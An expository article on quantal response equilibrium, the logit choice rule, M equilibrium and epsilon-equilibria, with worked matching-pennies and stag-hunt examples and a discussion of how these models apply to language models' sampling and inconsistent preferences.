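# Quantal response and other noisy-rationality models of how learned agents play games

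## Best response, rationalizability and agents without a fixed objective

In noisy-rationality models of games, players tend to pick better actions over worse ones but do not always pick the best. Standard game theory instead assumes that every player has a fixed payoff, chooses whatever maximizes it, and knows that everyone else does the same. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the best-known noisy alternative, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995, and experimenters have used it mostly to describe how people play in the laboratory. Researchers now fit the same models to learned agents, which are systems whose behaviour comes from training, such as language models and game-playing programs trained by reward (reinforcement learning). The fitted model includes a number for how noisy the player is. For a person in a laboratory, that number measures roughly how readily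 they pass up money, but it is much less clear what a learned agent's noise departs from, because the agent may have no single objective.

### Games, beliefs and best responses

A game in matrix form has players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. The table shows an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

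| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann does not know what Bob will do, so she needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each of his actions. An action's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. If she thinks l and c are equally likely and rules out r, then x has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, y also has 2, and z has 0. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given a belief, so here x and y are both best responses. If she were certain of r instead, her only best response would be z, with a payoff of 4.

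Players may also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of their actions. Some games have no stable outcome unless players do this. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can beat a player whose choice is predictable, so the stable outcome is for both to play heads half the time.

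That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may mix. Ann and Bob's game has three: (x, l), (y, c), and a mixed one in which Ann plays x and y with equal probability and Bob does the same with l and c.

### Rationalizability

A Nash equilibrium requires players to be rational and to be right about what the others will do. In a game played once without communication, players have no obvious way to form such accurate beliefs. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that rationality requires only a choice that some internally consistent set of beliefs can justify. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently reached the same concept. The rationalizable actions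 are those left after deleting every action that is not a best response to any belief, then repeating the test on the smaller game until no more actions can be deleted.

In the game above, r gives Bob a payoff of 0 whatever Ann does, while l gives him 3, 1 or 4. No belief about Ann makes r a best response, so we delete it. Ann's z survives this first round because it is her best reply to r. Once r is deleted, z gives her 0 against both l and c, while x gives her at least 1, so we delete z too. The deletion then stops, because x and l are best replies to each other, and so are y and c.

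Four combinations are left, and two of them, (x, c) and (y, l), are not Nash equilibria. Ann may play x because she expects Bob to play l, while Bob plays c because he expects Ann to play y. Each reasons correctly from a mistaken belief about what the other will do, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Each further round of deletion requires another layer of belief. Removing r requires only that Bob is rational. To remove z, Ann must be rational and must also believe that Bob is. A longer chain of deletions would require her to believe that Bob believes that she is rational, and so on. Common belief in rationality includes every such layer: everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, theorists have since proved that players who are rational and share common belief in rationality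 play only actions that survive the deletion. They have also proved that, for any game, one can construct beliefs under which all the surviving combinations of actions are consistent with those two assumptions. (With three or more players, the result requires that a player may believe the opponents' choices to be correlated.) Common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash equilibrium, though textbooks often conflate the two.

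How much this assumption matters depends on the payoffs. In the example, z is a best response only if Ann gives r a probability of at least 4/11, about 36%, so modest doubt about Bob's competence doesn't make z worth playing. If Ann's payoff at (z, r) were 400 instead of 4, the deletion procedure would still remove z, but a probability of about half a percent on r would be enough to make z her best choice. Deleting z would then be justified only if Ann were nearly certain that Bob would never play r by mistake.

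### Stochastic choice and the logit rule

Theories of stochastic choice, which come from psychology, predict how often a person will choose each option, whereas standard theory predicts only which one. In the experiments behind the work of Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s, people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense, and their answers were erratic when the two were close and reliable when they were far apart. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, apply the idea to games by replacing intensity with expected payoff. Luce's simplest rule sets the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total payoff, so with payoffs of 2 and 1 the better option is chosen two thirds of the time. The rule doesn't work for negative payoffs. Adding 10 to both payoffs also lowers the better option's probability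 to 12/23, or 52%, even though it changes nothing strategic.

The logit rule repairs both faults by passing payoffs through an exponential. If U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the player chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ U(a)) / Σ exp(λ U(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The precision parameter λ sets how sharply choice responds to payoff. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely; as λ grows without limit the rule approaches exact best response. Between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the better one has a probability of 55% at λ = 0.2 and 88% at λ = 2. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. Units do matter. Multiplying all payoffs by ten does the same thing as multiplying λ by ten, which means that a value of λ tells a reader nothing until the payoff scale comes with it.

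Under this rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, but no mistake is impossible. Suppose that Bob expects x and y with equal probability, so that l and c are worth 2 to him and r is worth 0. He plays r about 6% of the time at λ = 1 and about 0.9% at λ = 2. Ann can ignore either probability in the original game. In the version with the 400, even 0.9% makes z her best response, although common belief in rationality had eliminated it. Quantal response equilibrium extends this reasoning to all players at once by requiring each to respond noisily to the others' actual, noisy behaviour.

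### Token sampling and temperature

A language model can also choose at random, with a formula that looks the same. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random using those probabilities. Before the conversion, the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. At temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 64%. Halving the temperature raises that to 87%, and doubling it lowers it to 45%. At temperature zero, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, the model always takes the most likely token. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens from the draw.

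When a model must answer a two-option question with the single token "A" or "B", its choices follow the logit rule exactly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling at temperature τ is the standard logit model of economics, with token scores in the role of utilities. Treating these scores as payoffs requires the further assumption that a label's score rises linearly, at some rate κ, with the utility of the option it labels. Under that assumption, the precision parameter is λ = κ/τ, and lowering the temperature makes the model a better maximizer. Without it, lowering the temperature only makes the model more predictable, and at temperature zero the model will repeat a bad choice every time if that choice's token has the highest score. A model that reasons before it answers departs further from the formula, because it first samples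 a long text and the randomness in that text affects the final choice.

### Why exact maximization fits learned agents badly

The definitions so far take the payoffs as given. This is reasonable in experiments where people play for money, but harder to justify for learned agents. Reinforcement learning uses a specified reward during training, but the finished policy is a set of numerical weights with no utility function to inspect. A language model does not even have an agreed reward for the game being played. The prompt may give a payoff table, but whether those numbers determine the model's answer is an open question.

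Choices also depend on things the payoff table leaves out, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and random sampling. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed the result of a test for consistent ranking in 8 of 30 cases. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The models almost never ranked options in a cycle and respected plain dominance, but moving a portfolio to a different place in the menu could change its score, as could adding a third portfolio worse than the other two. Under the logit rule with fixed utilities, adding a third portfolio could not have this effect, because the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their payoffs.

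### Three ways to be inconsistent

People who say that a model has "inconsistent objectives" may mean that it pursues a fixed objective with error, that its objective varies from one draw to the next, or that no objective orders its choices at all. The differences matter for interpreting a noise parameter, which represents a failure to achieve an objective only when that objective is fixed.

Errors and shifting valuations can produce identical choice frequencies. An agent that always values option A at 2 and option B at 1, and chooses by the logit rule with λ = 1, picks A 73% of the time. A second agent never errs, but its valuation of each option receives a fresh random shock before every choice. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this agent picks A exactly as often as the first. The match holds for every menu and every set of payoffs,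 so no amount of data on choice frequencies can distinguish the two agents. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, stress that the two interpretations have different implications for rationality. Rationalizability, with uncertainty about payoffs added, still applies to an agent with shifting valuations because it plays a best response every time, but it does not apply to an agent that errs.

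A model that allows for only one kind of noise can mislead when both are present. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, consider a chooser who is mildly risk-averse on average, but whose risk attitude varies from trial to trial and whose choices also contain some logit error. Offered $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, this chooser takes the gamble 53% of the time. Anyone fitting a single utility function with error would conclude that the chooser is risk-seeking.

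The match between error and variation depends on shocks that hit each option separately. If whole rankings change from draw to draw, the difference can show up in the choice frequencies. Suppose an agent adopts one of three rankings at random, with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. No fixed set of values with independent, identically distributed errors can generate this cycle, which is a form of the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

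Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for patterns of this sort in seven open-weight models. They had each model repeatedly compare 50 items in pairs, in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If a model's choices came from one ordering plus independent noise, then whenever A usually beat B and B usually beat C, A would beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. The models violated this condition far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of options fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.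 In most cases, a mixture of several orderings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering.

The orderings in such a mixture do not necessarily represent separate sets of values. Several orderings also appeared for city populations, a subject that hardly involves values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also concede that errors correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture.

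The third meaning covers agents whose choices no mixture of rankings can explain. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture of rankings the three frequencies add up to at most 2. If an agent made each of those choices 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, and no objective, fixed or varying at random, would account for its behavior. An objective that depends on which pair is on offer, or on which option comes first, could fit these choices, but an objective that changes with every question cannot be used to predict the next answer, and a payoff table cannot represent it.

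The evidence against a single utility function is mixed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments such as "how much would this person pay for this flight?" and found large, persistent departures from any one utility function, though these judgments were about somebody else's preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven models predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fit, on subjects ranging from animals to government policy. These results are compatible, because a ranking can predict most choices between pairs correctly even if its errors follow patterns that independent noise would not produce. As the second paper's title indicates, a utility function that predicts which of two outcomes a model will pick may still fail to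 predict what the model does when the outcome is offered as a reward, which is much closer to a payoff in a game.

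## Computing a quantal response equilibrium

The logit rule turns a player's expected payoffs into choice probabilities. In a game, those payoffs depend on what the other players do, and if the others also choose by the logit rule, there is no natural place to start the calculation. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, dealt with this by looking for probabilities that reproduce themselves. Take a probability for every action of every player, compute the expected payoffs that result, and apply the response rule to those payoffs. If the same probabilities come back, they are a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). With the logit rule, the condition for each player i and each action a is

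σᵢ(a) = exp(λ Uᵢ(a, σ)) / Σ exp(λ Uᵢ(b, σ)),

where σ stands for everyone's probabilities, Uᵢ(a, σ) is player i's expected payoff from a when the others play according to σ, and the sum runs over i's actions b. A point that a rule maps to itself is called a fixed point. Nash equilibrium is a fixed point too, of exact best responses. QRE replaces the exact best responses with noisy ones but keeps the assumption of correct beliefs: everybody makes mistakes, and everybody knows how often everybody else makes them.

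### Asymmetric matching pennies

The standard example is asymmetric matching pennies. Row wants the two choices to match, Column wants them to differ, and Row receives a special payoff k for matching on Top and Left.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Goeree and colleagues analyse the game with k = 10 in their 2018 primer, but here k is 8 unless stated otherwise. *Do Language Models Mix?* studies language models playing games of this family.

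Let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Top earns Row kq + (1 − q) on average and Bottom earns q + 2(1 − q), so Top's advantage is kq − 1. Left earns Column p + 2(1 − p) and Right earns 2p + (1 − p), so Left's advantage is 1 − 2p. In a Nash equilibrium both players mix, which requires both advantages to be zero, so p = 1/2 and q = 1/k, or 0.125 at k = 8.

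With two actions, the logit rule depends only on the payoff gap, and the QRE conditions become

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(kq − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

This pair of equations has no closed-form solution, but a candidate is easy to check. At λ = 1, p = 0.843 gives Left an advantage of −0.686, so q = 0.335. Top's advantage is then 8 × 0.335 − 1 = 1.68, and the logit rule gives p = 0.843 again. In this equilibrium, Row plays Top 84% of the time instead of the Nash 50%, and Column plays Left 33% of the time instead of 12.5%.

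| λ | p (Top) | q (Left) | Top's advantage, 8q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.774 | 0.432 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 0.843 | 0.335 | 1.68 |
| 1.2 | 0.847 | 0.303 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.219 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.173 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.679 | 0.144 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.595 | 0.130 | 0.04 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0 |

As λ increases, Row's probability of Top rises from 0.5 to a peak near 0.85 and then falls back to 0.5. A higher λ makes Row more sensitive to Top's advantage, which pushes p up. It also makes Column more sensitive, so Column moves away from Left, which shrinks Top's advantage. Row's growing sensitivity has the larger effect up to about λ = 1.2, and the shrinking advantage has the larger effect beyond that. As a result, λ can't be inferred from Row's play alone. Row chooses Top 77% of the time both at λ = 0.5 and at about λ = 2.75,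 but Column chooses Left 43% of the time at the lower value and 18% at the higher.

### The own-payoff effect

In this game's Nash equilibrium, Row's prize k appears in q = 1/k but not in p = 1/2, so raising k changes only what Column does. Row's mixture stays the same because it has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs have not changed. This prediction is odd because most people would expect a player to go after a bigger prize more often. That expected response is called the own-payoff effect.

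QRE predicts that Row plays Top more often as k rises. If q, the probability that Column plays Left, stayed fixed, a higher k would increase Top's advantage and Row would play Top more. Column responds by playing Left less, which cancels only part of the increase, because Column moves away from Left only if Row does play Top more. At λ = 1, raising k from 2 to 4, 8 and 10 raises p, the probability that Row plays Top, from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.84 and 0.89, and lowers q from 0.50 to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.31.

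Human data are mostly consistent with this. Jack Ochs ran a similar game in 1995 in which Row's larger prize was four times the smaller one, and the Nash prediction for Row was again 50%. According to figures in *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016), Row players chose the action with the larger prize 52.7% of the time in the first sixteen rounds, 57.3% in the next sixteen and 61.0% in the sixteen after that. The figure fell to 45.5% in the last four rounds, which no logit QRE of this game allows, though four rounds is a small sample.

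### Existence, limits and multiple equilibria

Every finite game has at least one QRE. Computing expected payoffs from the players' choice probabilities and then applying the logit response defines a continuous map from the set of possible choice probabilities to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has a fixed point, which is a QRE. Continuity is the only property of the logit formula that the argument uses.

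At λ = 0 payoffs have no influence, so the only QRE has everyone choosing uniformly at random. If a sequence of logit QREs converges as λ grows without limit, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. If action a stayed worse than action b by d, the odds of a against b would be exp(−λd), which goes to zero, so only best responses keep any probability in the limit. But McKelvey and Palfrey proved that QREs approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria.

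At moderate λ, a QRE may be far from any Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a claim within a fixed range. Both receive the lower claim, except that a small sum passes from the higher claimant to the lower. Slightly undercutting the other player always pays, so the Nash equilibrium is the lowest possible claim. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that for some payoffs the logit equilibrium puts almost all its probability at the top of the range. When the reward for undercutting is small and the other player's claim is noisy, a low claim mostly lowers one's own payment.

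The matching pennies game has a single QRE at each λ, but coordination games can have several. The stag hunt in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a chapter by the economist James Bland, gives each player 4 if both choose the joint venture, 0 to a player who chooses it alone, and a safe payoff a to anyone who stays out. If a = 1 and both players join with probability p, joining has an expected advantage of 4p − 1 over staying out. The symmetric Nash equilibria are at p = 0, 1/4 and 1. The game has one symmetric QRE below about λ = 3.6 and three above it. At λ = 5, the three are at p = 0.008, at 0.17 and above 0.999.

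To choose one equilibrium as the prediction, McKelvey and Palfrey start from uniform play at λ = 0 and follow the solution continuously as λ increases. In almost all games this path, called the principal branch, leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium. Turocy (2005) showed in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that in two-player games with two actions each, the branch ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who picks each action with equal probability. With a = 1, joining earns 2 on average against such an opponent and staying out earns 1, so the branch rises to p = 1. With a = 3, the branch ends with both players staying out, although each would earn more if they both joined. Following the principal branch is a convention for choosing among equilibria,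 and players who already have a habit of joining could well play an equilibrium on another branch.

### Following the path from λ = 0

The obvious method is to guess some probabilities, compute the responses, feed these back in and repeat. This works when λ is small, but in matching pennies at λ = 5 it doesn't converge. Starting from 50–50 play, Row's probability of Top soon alternates between nearly 1 and about 0.01, and never gets near the solution at 0.68. In a 2016 tutorial, Turocy warns readers not to listen to people who use such methods.

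Path-following avoids the problem by starting at λ = 0, where the equilibrium is known, and then repeating two operations, so it never needs a blind guess.

1. The predictor computes the direction in which the solution is moving and takes a short step that way. In matching pennies at λ = 0, the slope of p with respect to λ is a quarter of Top's advantage, 3/4, and the slope of q is zero. A step to λ = 0.1 therefore predicts p = 0.575 and q = 0.5.
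2. The corrector puts this estimate back into the equilibrium equations, measures how far they are from holding, and uses Newton's method to close the gap. Here it moves the estimate to p = 0.574 and q = 0.496, the values in the table.

If the corrector needs many rounds, the step was too long, and the program shortens the next one. Bland's chapter adds that the equations behave better when written for the logarithms of the probabilities, as log σ(a) − log σ(b) = λ(U(a) − U(b)), because a step then cannot produce a negative probability. It also has the program measure its steps along the curve, treating λ as another unknown, because some branches turn back on themselves. The two lower solutions in the stag hunt lie on such a branch, which comes in from large λ, turns at about λ = 3.6 and returns to large λ. A program that only increased λ from zero would miss this branch, so finding it requires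 starting near another Nash equilibrium and tracing backwards.

The open-source package Gambit carries out the whole procedure. In its documentation, *Quantal response equilibria* works through Ochs's game with payoffs converted to money. For this game, the function logit_solve_branch returns 193 points on the path from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium, and logit_solve_lambda returns the solution at any chosen λ. At λ = 1, 2 and 3, Row plays the action with the larger prize with probability 0.587, 0.618 and 0.617. The probability rises and then falls, as in the table above, but at different values of λ because the payoffs are on a different scale. When a game is written as a tree of successive moves, Gambit by default applies the noise separately at each decision.

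The main limitation is the size of the game. Each step requires the derivative of every action's expected payoff with respect to every other action's probability, and in 2016 Turocy put the practical limit for fitting a QRE at perhaps 100 actions in total. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2025) gives advice on adapting the method to games with different structures. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a method that replaces exact solutions with simulated ones and can handle games with several equilibria.

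### Two derivations of the logit rule

The logit formula, assumed so far, can be derived from either random variation in payoffs or a preference for randomness, and the two derivations describe very different agents.

Start with the agent whose valuations shift, which sees U(a) + ε(a)/λ and picks whichever action looks best. Each shock ε(a) is an independent Gumbel draw, which falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If the shock to a equals x, then a beats another action b whenever ε(b) is below x + λ(U(a) − U(b)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other actions and averaging over x gives

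P(a) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp(λ(U(b) − U(a))),

with the sum running over all actions, including a itself. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λU(a)) produces the logit rule. Other shocks give other rules. Normally distributed shocks lead to the probit rule, which has a similar S-shape but no such tidy formula.

The other derivation has no shocks. The agent chooses a whole distribution P over actions so as to maximize

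Σ P(a) U(a) + (1/λ) H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(a) log P(a).

H is the entropy of the distribution, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Setting the objective's derivative with respect to each P(a) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives log P(a) = λU(a) + a constant, which is the logit rule again. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and λ = 1, the objective equals 2 if the agent always chooses the better action, 1.5 + 0.69 = 2.19 for an even split, and 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31 for the logit mixture of 73% and 27%. The factor 1/λ is the amount of payoff the agent will give up for one more unit of entropy.

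We cannot tell from choice frequencies whether an agent makes errors or has shifting valuations. The entropy derivation adds a third possibility, that the agent makes no mistakes and has a fixed goal that differs from the one in the payoff table.

### Structural and regular QRE

Economists have built two general versions of QRE on this ambiguity. In a structural QRE, each player's payoffs really vary, through private shocks that average zero and are independent of the other players' shocks. Each player always takes the action with the highest payoff after the shocks are added. A structural QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which players have private information about their own payoffs. The shocks might represent misperception, but Goeree and colleagues also mention differences in risk aversion, envy or altruism.

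Without restrictions on the shocks, structural QRE can reproduce any behaviour, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. In an example adapted from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their shocks are normal with mean zero. The variance is 10 for the option worth 1 and 0.01 for the other two. The agent then chooses the option worth 1 about 26% of the time, when its shock is large and positive, and almost never chooses the option worth 2.

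Regular QRE leaves the shocks out. Payoffs are fixed, and a response function turns expected payoffs directly into probabilities. The function can be anything that satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority.** Every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity.** The probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness.** If an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
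- **Monotonicity.** An action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

The logit rule satisfies all four. More generally, a structural QRE is regular if the shocks have full support and are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the options' labels leaves the shocks' joint distribution unchanged. Independent shocks from one common distribution are interchangeable. Some regular responses have no structural counterpart. With additive shocks, adding a constant to every payoff never changes the choice probabilities, but under Luce's ratio rule it can. This difference matters in practice because noise may grow with the stakes. A 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments in which choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred, and a version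 of Luce's rule fitted those choices better than logit did.

The own-payoff effect follows from the axioms alone. In matching pennies, responsiveness makes Row's p an increasing function of q and Column's q a decreasing function of p. The two curves cross once, so there is a single equilibrium. Increasing k raises Row's whole curve, which moves the equilibrium along Column's curve, so Row plays Top more often and Column plays Left less often. Goeree and colleagues prove this for a closely related game, and their proof does not use λ.

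Language models may fail the axioms in a way people usually don't. Continuity and monotonicity imply that two actions with equal expected payoffs have equal probabilities. A model that favours whichever option comes first in the prompt violates this. Shuffling the order and averaging over it can make the options symmetric again, but anyone who then fits λ to the averages is treating a systematic bias as noise.

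### Keeping only the ranking

QRE still makes one strong assumption, that players' beliefs are exactly right. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, find this hard to reconcile with players who make mistakes, since even a computer can only approximate the solutions to the equations that define a QRE. In their example game, each player has one action that is better whatever the other does. A perfect maximizer can play this game correctly without accurate beliefs, but a logit player can't, because the payoff gap between actions depends on the opponent's probabilities, and any error about those changes how often the logit player makes a mistake.

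Their alternative, M equilibrium, restricts only how actions are ranked. Each player's choice probabilities must have the same order as the actions' expected payoffs under that player's beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong, but they must rank the actions' expected payoffs in the same order as the opponent's true choice probabilities would. The result is a region instead of a point. In matching pennies with k = 8, p can be anything from 0.5 to 1 and q anything from 0.125 to 0.5, a rectangle that covers 3/16 of all possible combinations. Every (p, q) pair in the λ table lies in this rectangle or on its edge. Row may hold any belief that puts Left above 12.5%, so a Row player who expects Left 90% of the time, when the true figure is 30%, is still in equilibrium.

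A related family of models yields definite choice probabilities from the ranking of the actions alone. Goeree and Louis call it μ equilibrium, where μ lists the probabilities of choosing the best action, the second best and so on, and is unrelated to the noise parameter μ. If both players choose the better of their two actions 80% of the time, the solution at k = 8 is p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, which can be found without numerical path-following. The solution is the same at k = 80, even though Top's advantage rises from 0.6 to 15.

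M equilibrium permits an own-payoff effect but does not predict one when k goes from 8 to 10, because p can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1 in both games. It also can't be used to rank agents by how noisy they are. Because it predicts a region without assigning a probability to a particular set of observed choices, comparing it with other models by likelihood requires further assumptions. Goeree and Louis did find evidence that the looser theory is needed. They ran five versions of a matching pennies game for which Nash equilibrium and QRE make the same prediction, and people's choices and stated beliefs differed substantially between versions. The results were consistent with M equilibrium, but a theory that allows a whole region can fit such differences without explaining them.

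The ranking models have one clear advantage for learned agents, whose payoff units are usually unknown. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by ten leaves these models' predictions unchanged but would move a QRE at a fixed λ. The models still assume that the payoff table gives the agent's objective, up to that change of scale. An agent that also cared about Column's earnings could rank its actions differently, and the rectangle would then be in the wrong place.

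## Bounding the loss instead: epsilon-equilibria and exploitability

QRE and M equilibrium both restrict the pattern of a player's mistakes, whereas an epsilon-equilibrium limits only how much expected payoff the player loses through them. It is a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε in expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. When ε = 0, it is a Nash equilibrium.

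### Average loss and the loss from each action

This definition compares a player's average payoff with the best available, so it tolerates bad mistakes if they are rare. In Ann and Bob's game, suppose Ann plays x and y equally often, while Bob plays r 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between l and c. For Bob, l and c are each worth 2 and r is worth 0, so he loses 0.02 on average. Ann loses less than that, so the profile is an epsilon-equilibrium at ε = 0.02.

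A stricter version, the well-supported epsilon-equilibrium, requires every action a player ever uses to be within ε of the best one. Bob's r falls short by 2, so the same profile passes the stricter test only if ε is at least 2. Under the weaker version, a player whose average loss is ε can choose actions that lose more than d at most ε/d of the time.

Both versions count only a player's own loss. If Ann gets 400 at (z, r), Bob's 1% chance of a mistake lowers his expected payoff by only 0.02 but is enough to change her best response, so she needs a belief about his ε as well as his payoffs.

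### A region instead of a point

David Levine, in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, describes an experiment by Charles Holt and Jacob Goeree in which people played the matching pennies game once, with k = 8 and every payoff multiplied by 40. Row players chose Top 96% of the time and Column players chose Left 16% of the time, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts 50% and 12.5%. No logit QRE with a single λ for both players fits these results, because Row's probability of Top in such an equilibrium never rises much above 85%.

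The losses were nevertheless small. In the original units, Top's expected payoff was higher by 8 × 0.16 − 1 = 0.28, and Row players failed to choose it 4% of the time, so they lost 0.011 on average. Column players lost 0.92 in expectation when they chose Left, which they did 16% of the time, so they lost 0.147 on average. Together, the two groups' play was therefore an epsilon-equilibrium with ε = 0.147, the larger of the two average losses.

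But many other strategy profiles are also epsilon-equilibria at that ε. Row may play Top anywhere from about 41% to 100% of the time. Row can even play Top 45% of the time while Column plays Left 15% of the time, although both players are then choosing their worse action more often than their better one. The monotonicity axiom of regular QRE rules that out, but the definition of an epsilon-equilibrium doesn't restrict which errors are more likely.

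Levine finds the same weakness in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In experiments, players earned an average of $0.99 less per game than they would have with a best response. With ε set at $0.99, the theory is consistent with half of the offers being $5.00, but also with all of them being $0.05. He objects that the concept "makes too many predictions".

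### From λ to ε

Every logit QRE is an epsilon-equilibrium in the average sense, and λ limits how large ε can be. The proof uses the entropy derivation of the logit rule, in which the player maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy H(P). One option is always to take the best action, whose payoff we can call U\*. That option has zero entropy, so the logit mixture must score at least as well:

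Σ P(a) U(a) + (1/λ) H(P) ≥ U\*.

Moving terms across gives

U\* − Σ P(a) U(a) ≤ H(P)/λ ≤ (log n)/λ,

because the entropy of a choice among n actions is at most the natural logarithm of n. In a QRE each player responds to the others' true probabilities, so the inequality holds for everyone at once.

With 100 actions, payoffs in dollars and λ = 10, the average loss is at most 4.61/10, or 46 cents. The true loss is usually well below this. If 99 of the actions are each 36 cents worse than the best one, close to the worst case, the player loses 26 cents on average. In matching pennies with k = 8 and λ = 5, the bound is 0.14 and both players lose about 0.05. Row still plays Top 68% of the time, far from the 50% of the Nash equilibrium.

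The bound does not hold for the stricter version. A logit player gives every action some probability, so the strict ε equals the payoff gap between the best and worst actions, however large λ is. We also cannot infer λ from ε, because an agent can lose a given amount through many patterns of error that fit no λ.

### Cooperation that no exact equilibrium allows

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. One set of payoffs in *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) gives each player 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the other gets 0. Suppose two players repeat this game for 100 rounds and care about their average payoff. In the last round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect. This removes any reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round.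 The only Nash equilibrium outcome is defection in all 100 rounds, with an average payoff of 4.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Each earns 10 per round. The best deviation is to defect in round 100, which gains 4 points, or 0.04 per round. Full cooperation is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium at ε = 0.04, less than half a percent of what the players earn. It is also an epsilon-equilibrium at the same ε if both plan to stop cooperating after round 30, or after any other round, because the best deviation is always to stop one round early and gain 4 points.

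The economist Roy Radner introduced this kind of argument in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), where the players are firms in a cartel. If the firms are satisfied with nearly optimal profits and the industry lasts long enough relative to their number, there are approximate equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given length of time. When the firms are numerous relative to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to competition.

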